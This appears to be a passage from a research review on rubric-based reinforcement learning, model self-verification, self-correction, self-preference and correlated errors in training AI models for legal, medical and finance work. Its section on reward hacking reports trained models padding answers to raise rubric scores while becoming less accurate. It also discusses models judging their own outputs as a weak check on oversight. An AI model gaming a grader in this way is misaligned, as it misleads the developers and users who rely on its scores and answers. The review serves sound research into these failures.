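Rousse and Scapini argue in the *Journal of Expertise* that people should not hand accountability over to machines. Even if an AI system makes fewer mistakes than an accountant, investors and regulators may still want a person who can explain the decision and bear the consequences when a set of accounts turns out to be wrong. This argument doesn't depend on AI making many errors, so better models won't weaken it. It supports having a person approve finished work, but an accountant could do that for a model trained entirely on measured outcomes.

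Rousse and Scapini also share Al-Dahle's worry about training new experts. They follow "Maya", an accountant who learns to build AI-assisted business systems, and observe that generative AI lets novices produce work that once took a long apprenticeship. They ask how the next experts will develop their intuition, and call their answer exploratory. Al-Dahle fears that nobody would notice the loss of expertise for a decade, because models trained on the experts' work would still do well on benchmarks.

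Al-Dahle considers this danger new because, he says, every earlier loss of knowledge had an outside cause, such as plague or conquest. But *Value Creation and Knowledge Loss*, a study of the violin makers of Cremona, argues that craft knowledge, especially tacit knowledge, can also disappear when buyers don't fully recognise the value of the product. That makes the mechanism he describes less novel but more believable. Judging whether it is already happening requires evidence about junior hiring and how people learn professional skills.

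A shortage of experts would hold AI back only if AI still needed them. Al-Dahle allows that better synthetic data or reliable self-correction might one day let AI improve without human judgement, but writes that "we don't have those today". Researchers can test that claim by measuring how often current models catch their own errors.

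## The view that experts should write the criteria and machines should do the grading

Supporters of this view want experts to design the tasks and write down what a good answer to each one contains, rather than mark individual outputs. An automated grader would apply these criteria to every output, and experts would check a sample of its marks. Once a lawyer had written criteria for the trademark memo, the grader could use them to score every memo that a model produced about that contract.

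Much of the research comes from companies that sell expert data. Scale AI recruits professionals to write tasks and criteria for AI developers, and its researchers published the version of the method that later papers build on. Handshake AI is in the same business, and its researchers' paper, *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), recommends "always having human experts review and improve" the criteria that models write. Both companies gain if developers conclude that they need experts' criteria, so the most informative results come from comparisons in which those criteria could have performed worse than the alternatives.

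### How a rubric becomes a reward

Rubric-based reinforcement learning keeps the usual training loop and changes only the scoring. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each request its own rubric. A grader checks the answer against each criterion and records 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

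where w is a criterion's weight and c is the grader's verdict on it. A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion, such as whether the code passes its tests.

Suppose a lawyer writes three criteria for the trademark memo. The memo should explain that the licensee needs consent before using the mark on similar goods (weight 5), point out that the licence sets no royalties (weight 3), and offer a usable redraft (weight 2). A memo that meets only the first and third criteria scores (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7.

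The same memo might also assure the client that nothing the licensee does can endanger the registration. That is wrong under Article 53, and the client could lose the trademark as a result. The memo would still earn 0.7 because no criterion mentions the assurance. A memo that meets the same two criteria without the false assurance would also earn 0.7, so training would reward the two equally.

The lawyer could add a criterion with a negative weight, say −8 for telling the client that misuse can't affect the registration. Graders usually divide by the total of the positive weights alone, so the bad memo would score (5 + 2 − 8)/10, or −0.1, which many versions raise to 0. The penalty works only if the lawyer thinks of the mistake beforehand.

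*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that adding up weights also lets an answer make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. A memo that never mentions consent can still earn 0.5 by noting the missing royalties and offering a redraft. One remedy is to group criteria and give an answer credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it.

Grading is simple but takes many verdicts. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes software that asks the grader about one criterion at a time, because graders tend to confuse qualities that they assess together. The grader must explain each verdict and may reply that it can't assess a criterion. Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset has about 20,000 requests, with an average of 7.5 criteria each. If a model answers every request 16 times, one pass through the data requires about 2.4 million verdicts.

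Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for one mark out of ten. This worked better than the weighted sum. It also lets the grader mark an answer down for a mistake that no criterion covers, if the grader recognises it.

### Rubrics compared with overall marks

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and tested it on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with 48,562 criteria written by physicians. Training with rubrics gave scores up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on a grader's overall mark without a rubric. The gain was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. That test is scored against an answer key, so the improvement can't come from learning to write answers that a grader overrates.

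In a smaller experiment, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench requests, tested on 1,000 others, and compared ways of using experts' knowledge.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Grader's overall mark | 23.9% |
| Grader's overall mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
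| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Scale AI reported that the physicians' rubrics did no better than those a model wrote from reference answers. Rubrics the model wrote without reference answers did 3.9 points worse, and hardly better than overall marks from a grader that could see the reference answers. The experts seem to have contributed mainly their knowledge of what a good answer contains, which a model could turn into criteria.

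The result comes from only one small model, and GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both training and testing, so the model may have learned some of that grader's tendencies. Reference answers are also an incomplete record of what experts want. Tkachenko and colleagues found that HealthBench's human-written answers do not score highly under HealthBench's own rubrics. Physicians apparently include things in their criteria that they leave out of their answers, which may also be why imitating experts' answers came last.

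### What expert rubrics take to produce

The best public account of the work involved comes from *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), another Scale AI project, for which 182 law and finance professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. The lawyers all had a law degree, and the finance specialists had a master's degree, a Chartered Financial Analyst qualification or at least six years' experience. They based the tasks on their own work or on what clients ask them.

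Each task's author wrote between 10 and 30 criteria, weighted from −10 to 10. A second expert reviewed and edited them, and software checked that they followed the design rules, such as testing only one thing per criterion. The project also reviewed a random sample by hand.

One question asks how a bank can keep its liquidity ratio above the legal minimum during a shock in the government bond market, without having to sell assets. An answer earns 10 points for defining the ratio correctly and another 10 for giving at least three numerical warning signs, such as the share of top-tier assets falling below 75%. It earns 7 for saying the bank should use its existing borrowing arrangements. A grader can check all of this without knowing how to run a bank's treasury, because the author has put that knowledge into the criteria.

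In a final review, independent experts agreed that 93.9% of the criteria were accurate, relevant and well constructed. This is reassuring about the listed criteria but is much weaker evidence that none are missing, because the reviewers marked "agree" or "disagree" beside each existing criterion.

Experts can also check the machine grader. Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and several models mark answers to 101 tasks, criterion by criterion, then compared the marks to choose which model would grade the rest.

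Training requires far more tasks than a test like PRBench. Producing 20,000 tasks at the same effort per task would take about 18 times as much expert work as PRBench did. Paying experts also doesn't guarantee good criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues excluded the chemistry questions of ProfBench, a similar test, from their experiments because they found some of the expert criteria vague and the demands for numerical precision inconsistent.

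### When models write the criteria

Asking a model to write the rubric would save this work. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Model graders picked the same answer about 27 percentage points more often when they had human-written criteria than when they wrote their own. The models were good at listing a request's stated requirements but often missed implied ones, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. *RubricBench* deliberately uses hard pairs, including many in which the worse answer is longer or better formatted, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary work.

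Model-written criteria also tend to be too easy. In *PanCanBench* (2026), a test on pancreatic cancer, models scored an average of 17.9 points higher under AI-written rubrics than under human-curated ones, and the best reached 95.2%. Only 4 of the 22 models moved by more than one place in the ranking, so easy criteria can be good enough for comparing models. They are worse for training, which depends on differences between the scores. *RubricRAG* (2026) also finds that generated rubrics lack the detailed clinical criteria that human authors include.

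Results are better for general writing. In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter model write criteria for 19,000 writing tasks. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on them and let it see the criteria before it wrote. Its score on a writing benchmark rose from 0.681 to 0.863, above the larger model's 0.788. However, a model also did the scoring, using criteria generated for each request, so this shows less about what a professional would think of the writing.

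Three recent systems try to produce better criteria by giving the model that writes them extra information, such as search results or examples of good and bad answers.

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long reports with citations. Before training, a second model runs a search on each question and writes initial criteria from what it finds. During training, it compares the first model's latest reports and adds criteria for new strengths and weaknesses. If the first model starts copying sources word for word to get a better citation score, for example, the second can add a criterion that penalises copying. The system keeps the criteria with the widest spread of scores and drops those on which all the reports score the same, since these no longer separate good reports from bad.

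Shao and colleagues tested their model on four benchmarks, whose rubrics people had written or checked. Its average score rose from 53.9 before reinforcement learning to 65.6 after it, close to the 64.9 of OpenAI's Deep Research. On HealthBench, its score rose from 38.1 to 52.8. The training still relied on questions, many of them from real users, and on web pages the system found, but no expert wrote the criteria.

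Updating the criteria accounted for less than half of this gain, adding at most 2 points over using the initial ones throughout. In a short training run, criteria that a model wrote without searching for information first lowered the HealthBench score from 37.5 to 34.8, while criteria based on a search left it nearly unchanged at 37.9. The criteria didn't have to come from a stronger model. When the original 8-billion-parameter model both wrote the criteria and did the grading, the average after 1,000 training steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 using OpenAI's models.

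Shao and colleagues also tested the model on 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants that they prepared with medical experts. The model was competitive on the quality and use of evidence, but systems based on GPT-5 and Gemini recovered more of the facts that experts had listed for the final answer, and those facts may matter most in medicine or law.

In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) treat writing a rubric as a research task. An agent searches in up to ten steps for relevant facts and common mistakes, and a model turns its findings into about ten or eleven equally weighted criteria. The model being trained can also write the criteria for its next round of training.

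Mei and colleagues trained the same starting model on 1,000 tasks with criteria from different sources. Some of the results were:

| Source of the criteria | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks that supplied the tasks | 73.2 | 42.6 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5 | 73.7 | 43.0 | 74.8 |
| The model itself, third round | 72.4 | 39.5 | 78.0 |

Only ResearchQA scores answers with a rubric, and many of its criteria come from survey papers by experts. DeepResearchBench compares a report with one written by an expert, and MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam. The model's own criteria therefore helped most with exam questions and did slightly worse on written research, which is closer to professional work.

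Experts wrote only some of the benchmarks' criteria, although Mei and colleagues describe them as expert-authored. Models wrote the rubrics for 400 of the 1,000 training tasks, which came from the datasets by Gunjal and colleagues, and only 200 tasks came from HealthBench. The table therefore can't show whether a model's own criteria match those of experts.

Letting the model write its own criteria also stopped working after a few rounds. With a larger model, the average score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 by the fourth round, and training broke down completely in the fifth. Faults built up because each round's criteria came from a model that had trained on the previous round's. There was a warning sign one round before the fall, when many more answers began to score close to 0 or 1.

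**Rubricon.** The system by Tkachenko and colleagues, from October 2026, makes the most direct attempt to find what a rubric has left out. It collects answers to a task from a strong model and a weak one, writes five draft rubrics, and keeps the draft that best separates the two sets of answers. Then it looks for gaps in four ways:

- A model goes through the four rejected drafts for criteria that cover something the chosen one lacks.
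- A model breaks the task into separate requirements and checks whether the rubric covers each of them.
- A model writes deliberately bad answers that the rubric might fail to catch. A reviewer that can't see the rubric lists their faults.
- A model writes an answer that meets every criterion, and the reviewer lists what is still missing.

Requirements, faults and omissions that the rubric doesn't yet cover become new criteria. The system then removes criteria that the weak model's answers meet clearly more often than the strong model's, and those that an evasive answer could satisfy. For example, in a question about a friend whose throat swelled up after they ate peanuts, it deleted a criterion against saying that the problem could be managed at home, because an answer can meet that criterion without helping.

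To test the result, Tkachenko and colleagues had a grader score answers from eight models under both Rubricon's criteria and experts' criteria, then measured the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average over four benchmarks was 0.428, against 0.393 for the best alternative, and the highest was 0.516, on PRBench. Agreement with the expert criteria, which served as the standard, was therefore modest. Some disagreement is expected, because eight strong models will often write answers of similar quality.

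Training a 9-billion-parameter model with Rubricon's criteria on 1,204 HealthBench requests raised its score under the physicians' criteria by 20.5% on 500 other requests. Its final score was 4.5% higher than that of the same model trained with the best alternative automated method.

Rubricon can run without expert material, but these experiments often used some. It received experts' step-by-step reasoning for the PRBench tasks and human-written example answers for HealthBench. Experts therefore contributed to both the training result and the closest match with an expert ranking, though they supplied reasoning or answers rather than criteria.

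### Mistakes that nobody listed

Al-Dahle objected that a rubric covers only what its author knew to measure. DR Tulu and Rubricon weaken this objection because their criteria can change after the model makes a mistake, so nobody has to foresee every failure before training starts. In Rubricon's first round of revision, searching deliberately bad answers for faults raised agreement with the expert rankings from 0.362 to 0.388, more than any other step. A model had found some of the things experts cared about that the first drafts left out.

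But a model can only add a criterion for a fault it detects, and a reviewer with no knowledge of Article 53 would have passed the original trademark memo. Searching the statute first might have helped, but searching is less likely to help with knowledge that experts have never written down.

Models seem to be particularly weak at predicting mistakes. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the warnings about specific errors from their model-written rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that writing useful warnings requires knowing how a model is likely to fail, which "often demands human intuition and domain expertise". If so, experts' time would be better spent listing likely errors than listing what a good answer includes.

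In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, also at Scale AI, tested the objection directly. They trained a model on medical and scientific questions with a strong grader, then had other strong models compare it with the original. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges that saw only the answers preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things and had no criteria with negative weights, so adding material was a good way to raise the score. Most remedies for reward hacking act during training and leave the rubric's gaps in place, according to *RubricArmor* (2026), which tries to repair the rubric before training.

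This is strong evidence that a good grader can't make up for a poor rubric. It is weaker evidence against experts' rubrics, since the rubrics tested came from RubricHub, a model-generated collection. In the medical results, the model trained with the strong grader kept improving on HealthBench's physician-written criteria until the end of training, even though the judges without a rubric preferred the original model. Either those judges were wrong about the answers as a whole, or the physicians' criteria also give too little weight to errors and padding.

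More rubric scores can't show which explanation is right. If neither the training rubric nor the test rubric covers an error, a model can make it in every answer and still appear to improve. Physicians would need to compare whole answers from before and after training, without a rubric and without knowing which is which, and explain their choices. Any fault they mentioned that the rubric had missed could be added to the next version.

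## Whether a model can recognise its own errors

A model can improve from its own feedback only if it picks out its better work more reliably than chance. The *generation-verification gap* measures how much a model's outputs improve when it uses its own judgement to select among them.

### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the gap formally. A generator f answers questions, and J(f) is the average true score of its answers, such as the share that are right. A verifier g scores the same answers without access to the true scores, and a filter keeps the ones that g scores highly. Then

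gap(f, g) = J(f after filtering by g) − J(f)

In a closed loop, the same model generates the answers and filters them, and its next version learns to imitate the filtered answers. The gap is how much higher the filtered answers score, on average, than all the model's answers. If the next version's average score ends up within a small margin ε of the filtered answers' average, its gain is within ε of the gap, so a model whose gap is zero can improve by at most ε. Two of the models that Song and colleagues trained gained more than their gap, but only because training also taught them the required answer format.

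Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the model is right 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier accepts 270 of the 300 right ones and 140 of the 700 wrong ones, so about 66% of the answers it accepts are right. If the model is right only 5% of the time, the same verifier accepts 45 right answers and 190 wrong ones, so only about 19% of the answers it accepts are right.

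| Right before filtering | Right after filtering | Gap (points) | Gap as a share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 15 | 74% |
| 30% | 66% | 36 | 51% |
| 5% | 19% | 14 | 15% |
| 1% | 4% | 3 | 3% |

The same verifier therefore fails first on the hardest tasks, where improvement is most wanted. When the model is right 5% of the time, the verifier can accept only about one in every 190 wrong answers if 90% of the answers it accepts are to be right. The last column corresponds to what Song and colleagues call the relative gap. It distinguishes the first row, where there was little left to gain, from the third, where the verifier accepted too many wrong answers.

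The answers improve even in the third row, and a second round would raise the share of right answers from 19% to 52% if the verifier's error rates stayed the same. But the wrong answers that survive the first round are the kind the verifier tends to accept, so it will probably accept them again. In repeated self-training on school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size.

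### When checking is easier than producing

Solving a sudoku can take a long search, while checking a finished one only requires confirming that no number repeats in a row, column or box. Song and colleagues gave several models 288 small sudoku puzzles. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its solutions by its own judgement raised that by 17 points. The Qwen-2 models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained nothing from filtering, even though checking a sudoku is simple in principle.

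Self-checking helps less with obscure facts, because a model that doesn't know the answer has nothing to check a guess against. On 3,610 trivia questions, the same large model was right 41% of the time, and selecting among its own answers added less than a third of a percentage point. The difference was below one percentage point for every model size.

Song and colleagues also paired different generators and verifiers on mathematics problems. A stronger verifier widened the gap, while a stronger generator narrowed it because a better model's errors are harder to detect. Both effects apply when a model judges its own work. The relative gap still grew with training compute, so better judgement had the larger effect on these problems.

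Checking that a contract memo discusses every clause is like checking a sudoku, because the memo can be compared with the contract, but noticing that it omits Article 53 depends more on remembering that the article applies.

### Asking a model to correct itself

The simplest way to use a model's judgement is to ask it to review its answer and try again. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that this often made answers worse. After two rounds of review, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% on mathematics and from 75.8% to 41.8% on common-sense questions.

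Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the answer key to stop the model from revising its answer once it was right. With that help, GPT-3.5 scored 84.3% on mathematics and 89.7% on common-sense questions. The key prevented the model from replacing right answers with wrong ones, which it often did when it had to judge its own answers.

These results are for models from 2023. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five newer models and found that review usually helped, though the gains varied widely. On logic puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a formula, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6%. It corrected 17.9% of its answers and made no correct answer wrong. Across the five models, review removed about two-thirds of the errors on these puzzles.

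On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the same model improved only from 11% to 13.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 34.2% to 35.4%, because it changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong. Those shares are close, as one would expect if the model couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Stav and colleagues also had two models rate how easily the answers to various reasoning tasks could be checked, and review helped more on the tasks rated easier to check. They didn't test long-form writing, the kind of task closest to a memo.

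A model that fails to correct an error may lack the necessary knowledge, or may have it and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested which by placing the same wrong answer in either the user's message or the model's own reply, then letting the model continue. Fourteen models without special training in reasoning were on average 64.5% less likely to correct the error when it was in their own reply. At that rate, a model that corrected 80% of the user's errors would correct about 28% of its own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference, so the models had the knowledge but weren't using it.

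But these were planted errors, and some were as simple as a sum off by one. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. So models' tendency to overlook their own mistakes explains a small part of the problem. The remaining errors may well come from missing knowledge, although the test can't prove that.

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, should be better at recognising their own errors because their training text is full of corrections. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this by planting errors in their working. Qwen3-4B openly went back and recovered in 42.7% of cases on school mathematics and 81.9% on harder competition problems. DeepSeek's R1 models rarely corrected the planted error in writing, but they still gave the right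 final answer in 55 to 78% of cases on school mathematics. Reading such a model's working to see whether it noticed a mistake could therefore easily mislead an evaluator.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) finds that models are also better at locating their errors when the work is broken into separate steps, and that larger models locate them more precisely. A model can then restart from the step before the first error instead of rewriting everything.

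Better models don't necessarily correct a larger share of their mistakes, however. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), two weaker models corrected their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. The paper suggests that strong models no longer make the shallow errors, and that their remaining errors are deeper and harder to correct. This fits Song and colleagues' finding about stronger generators, but a comparison of three models is weak evidence for a general rule.

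### Facts a model can confirm but not recall

Song and colleagues' trivia result suggests that self-checking helps little with factual knowledge. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) controlled which facts the models had seen and reached a different conclusion. They invented 150 facts, such as "Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease", and wrote ten sentences stating each one. They trained eight open models on these sentences, drawn from four families and ranging from 3 to 14 billion parameters. During training, they asked each model to supply the fact ("What is the cure?") and to judge whether versions of it were right or wrong.

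The models learned to judge invented facts before they could supply them. This gap opened early in training and usually closed with more exposure, though it never closed in one small model. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to supply the invented facts collapsed, while the ability to judge them declined more slowly.

In a third phase, they changed the answers and trained the models on the new versions. When asked for the fact, the models gave the new answer, but they still accepted the old one as well. This is a serious problem for work where rules change. A model trained on an amended statute could write a correct memo and still approve another that followed the repealed wording. New legal texts often explain the current rule without listing every older statement that is now false.

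Davidson and colleagues then tested commercial models on real facts from 2002 to 2024, using closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. Newspapers and websites cover the S&P 500 heavily but lottery numbers hardly at all. In the judging task, half of the proposed answers were right and the rest were altered versions.

| Model | Supplies the fact correctly | Judges a proposed answer correctly | Difference (points) |
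|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 28 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 33 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 31 |

The differences make the judging look more useful than it is, because guessing would be right half the time. GPT 5.4 nano has the largest difference in the table, but its judgements are less accurate than guessing. The trend over time is more informative. The models could neither supply nor judge facts about old or little-reported events. With more coverage, they could judge the facts but not supply them, and with more still, they could do both. They could not do both for lottery numbers in any year.

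More reasoning didn't close the gap. When Davidson and colleagues raised GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium, it still supplied 45% of the facts. It accepted more of the right answers (90% instead of 82%), but also slightly more of the wrong ones (39% instead of 36%). At both settings it was about 2.3 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, so the extra effort would hardly have improved it as a filter. By comparison, the hypothetical verifier in the arithmetic above is 4.5 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one.

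Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap on trivia because the models had seen those facts often enough. Even the largest model missed more than half the questions, so this explanation works only if the models knew most of the facts either well or not at all. Another likely reason is that the two experiments used different kinds of wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues mostly made theirs by altering the correct answer, for example by changing a basketball score by up to ten points. Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers, and a model that gives a wrong answer has presumably already rated it as plausible.

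GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time when asked about basketball games from around 2013. When shown scores, it accepted 80% of the right ones and 12% of altered ones. If it judged its own answers equally well, a closed loop could filter out the ones it rejected, and 87% of the remaining answers would be right, compared with 50% without filtering. Davidson and colleagues didn't test whether it judges its own answers that well, and Song and colleagues' results give reason to doubt it.

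In professional work, someone also has to raise the right question. A model that leaves Article 53 out of every memo might still answer correctly if asked whether a licensee's misuse can lead to cancellation. A lawyer's rubric would include that question. In a closed loop, the model would benefit from this hidden knowledge only if it came up with the question itself.

### Self-preference

Models also tend to rate their own answers more highly than other judges do, a bias known as self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models placed it. All eight models showed the bias, which ranged from 0.32 places to 2.94 places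 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling the models who wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly, and ranking without a rubric made no clear difference.

Ansari and colleagues haven't completed their physicians' review, so nobody yet knows which rankings were closer to expert opinion. But the eight models can't all have ranked their own answers correctly. The results imply that they gave their own answers an average place of about 3.4, whereas the average place in a list of eight is 4.5.

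When a model prefers its own answer, it is often right to do so. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, studied tasks with known answers, using pairs in which only one answer was right. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in mathematics, it was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on general knowledge. Stronger models made fewer errors but tended to choose their own answer more often when it was wrong. Models did this less when they wrote out long reasoning before the verdict.

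In a closed loop, GRPO compares a model's eight memos only with one another, so self-preference cancels out if it raises all their scores equally. It does distort comparisons with memos written by other models or by a lawyer. The greater danger in a closed loop is that whatever led the model to write a mistake, such as a false belief about trademark law, will also lead it to approve the mistake.

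### Shared blind spots

Using a different model as the verifier may not solve this, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable.

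Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. Weaker models got higher marks than they deserved because the mistakes they shared with the marking model counted as correct. Better models also lost marks when they correctly answered questions that the marking model had got wrong.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula to show how much a second verifier helps. If two verifiers accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then the share of false claims that both accept is

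p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two verifiers that each accept 20% of false claims would both accept only 4% if their errors were independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, they would both accept 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 would lower that only to 8.2%.

Those two correlations come from Gorbett and colleagues' experiments on 15 open models, which used simple classifiers to read each model's internal activity. The average was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of classifier, that share was slightly higher across families than within them. A more accurate second verifier would usually help more than one from a different company.

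Changing the kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that a specialised judging model had made on HealthBench. Three ordinary language models judging the same cases repeated its error 55.8% of the time, about twice as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

Some shared errors are detectable without an expert. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error, even if no answer key is available. But models that accept only the false claim are consistent, so they pass the test. A model that was consistently wrong about Article 53 would pass it too.

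A reference answer or an expert's rubric can give the verifier the fact it is missing, but this works only if the verifier uses it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that model judges reliably followed reference answers that agreed with what they had learned in training, but tended to mark by what they had learned when the reference contradicted it. A grader given the amended statute may therefore still mark a memo by the old one.

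## Whether training on self-judged answers adds new ability

A model that can pick out its better answers can train on them, but it may only learn to give those answers more often. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) call this sharpening in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They explain that the model gets no outside information, so training can't add knowledge that it didn't already have in some form. Sharpening can still help because a model can contain a good answer and have trouble producing it.

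Huang and colleagues' simplest example uses the probability a model assigns to a whole answer. Models write word by word, and the most likely first word doesn't always lead to the most likely answer. Suppose a model begins with "Yes" 60% of the time and then splits evenly among four continuations, so each of those answers has a probability of 15%. It begins with "No" 40% of the time and then continues the same way 90% of the time, giving that answer a probability of 36%. Choosing the most likely word at each step leads to one of the 15% answers, while drawing many answers and keeping the most likely one finds the 36% answer. The researchers tried this with 50 answers per question on seven models and six tasks, and it often improved accuracy. Training on the selected answers then let a model give them without repeated sampling.

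Such training pushes a model toward the answer it rated highest before training. If that answer is a memo that leaves out Article 53, training makes the model omit the article more consistently.

### Sampling the original model

To find out whether training added ability, researchers give the original model many attempts at each problem. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If training raises pass@1 but not pass@256, the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time. If the trained model solves problems that the original failed in all 256 attempts, it may have gained new ability.

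However, the test can't distinguish problems a model never solves from problems it solves very rarely. A model that is right once in 1,000 attempts has only a 23% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, compared with 92% for a model that is right once in 100. Lucky guesses also count as successes when the answer is a short number, unless someone reads the working.

### Self-judged training compared with true labels

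Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, measured how much a model can improve in a strict closed loop in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*. Their main experiments used Google's open Gemma 3 models on "knights and knaves" puzzles. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. For example, if A says "B is a knave" and B says "We are both knights", A must be the knight and B the knave. Each puzzle has one solution, and adding people makes it harder.

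The model wrote eight answers to each puzzle and then judged each answer 16 times. In the basic version, an answer counted as right if at least 60% of the verdicts were favourable and as wrong if at least 60% were unfavourable. The rest were discarded. Training then made the answers judged right more likely relative to those judged wrong. Qi and colleagues also tried three other versions. In one, the model criticised and rewrote its answers for up to four rounds. In another, they repeated the whole procedure three times. In the third, a "curriculum", they trained the model on puzzles with two or three people and then on puzzles with four or five.

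These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model on test puzzles with two to eight people:

| Training | 2–3 people | 6–8 people | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| Own verdicts, one round | 70.9% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| Own verdicts, with critique and rewriting | 75.8% | 17.1% | 42.2% |
| Own verdicts, three rounds | 75.2% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| Own verdicts, curriculum | 76.2% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
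| True labels, one round | 78.4% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
| Own verdicts on easier puzzles, then true labels on harder ones | 80.8% | 29.8% | 53.3% |
| True labels, curriculum | 84.2% | 28.2% | 53.3% |

The fair comparisons are between 40.7% and 46.6% for one round, and between 44.8% and 53.3% for the curriculum. The last two rows suggest a way to use fewer true labels, since the model did equally well overall whether the first stage used its own verdicts or true labels. The reverse order, with true labels first, reached only 48.0%.

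Each further round of the loop helped less. The first round added 9.7 points, the second 2.6 and the third 0.8. These figures slightly overstate what the closed loop can achieve, because they come from the best of four cut-offs for accepting an answer, and a developer would need true answers to know which cut-off to choose. At the other three cut-offs, the model was worse after the third round than after the second.

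The gains depended heavily on model size. The 1-billion-parameter model barely improved, from 7.8% to at most 8.4%. With critique and rewriting, the 12-billion-parameter model rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it reached after one round of training on true labels.

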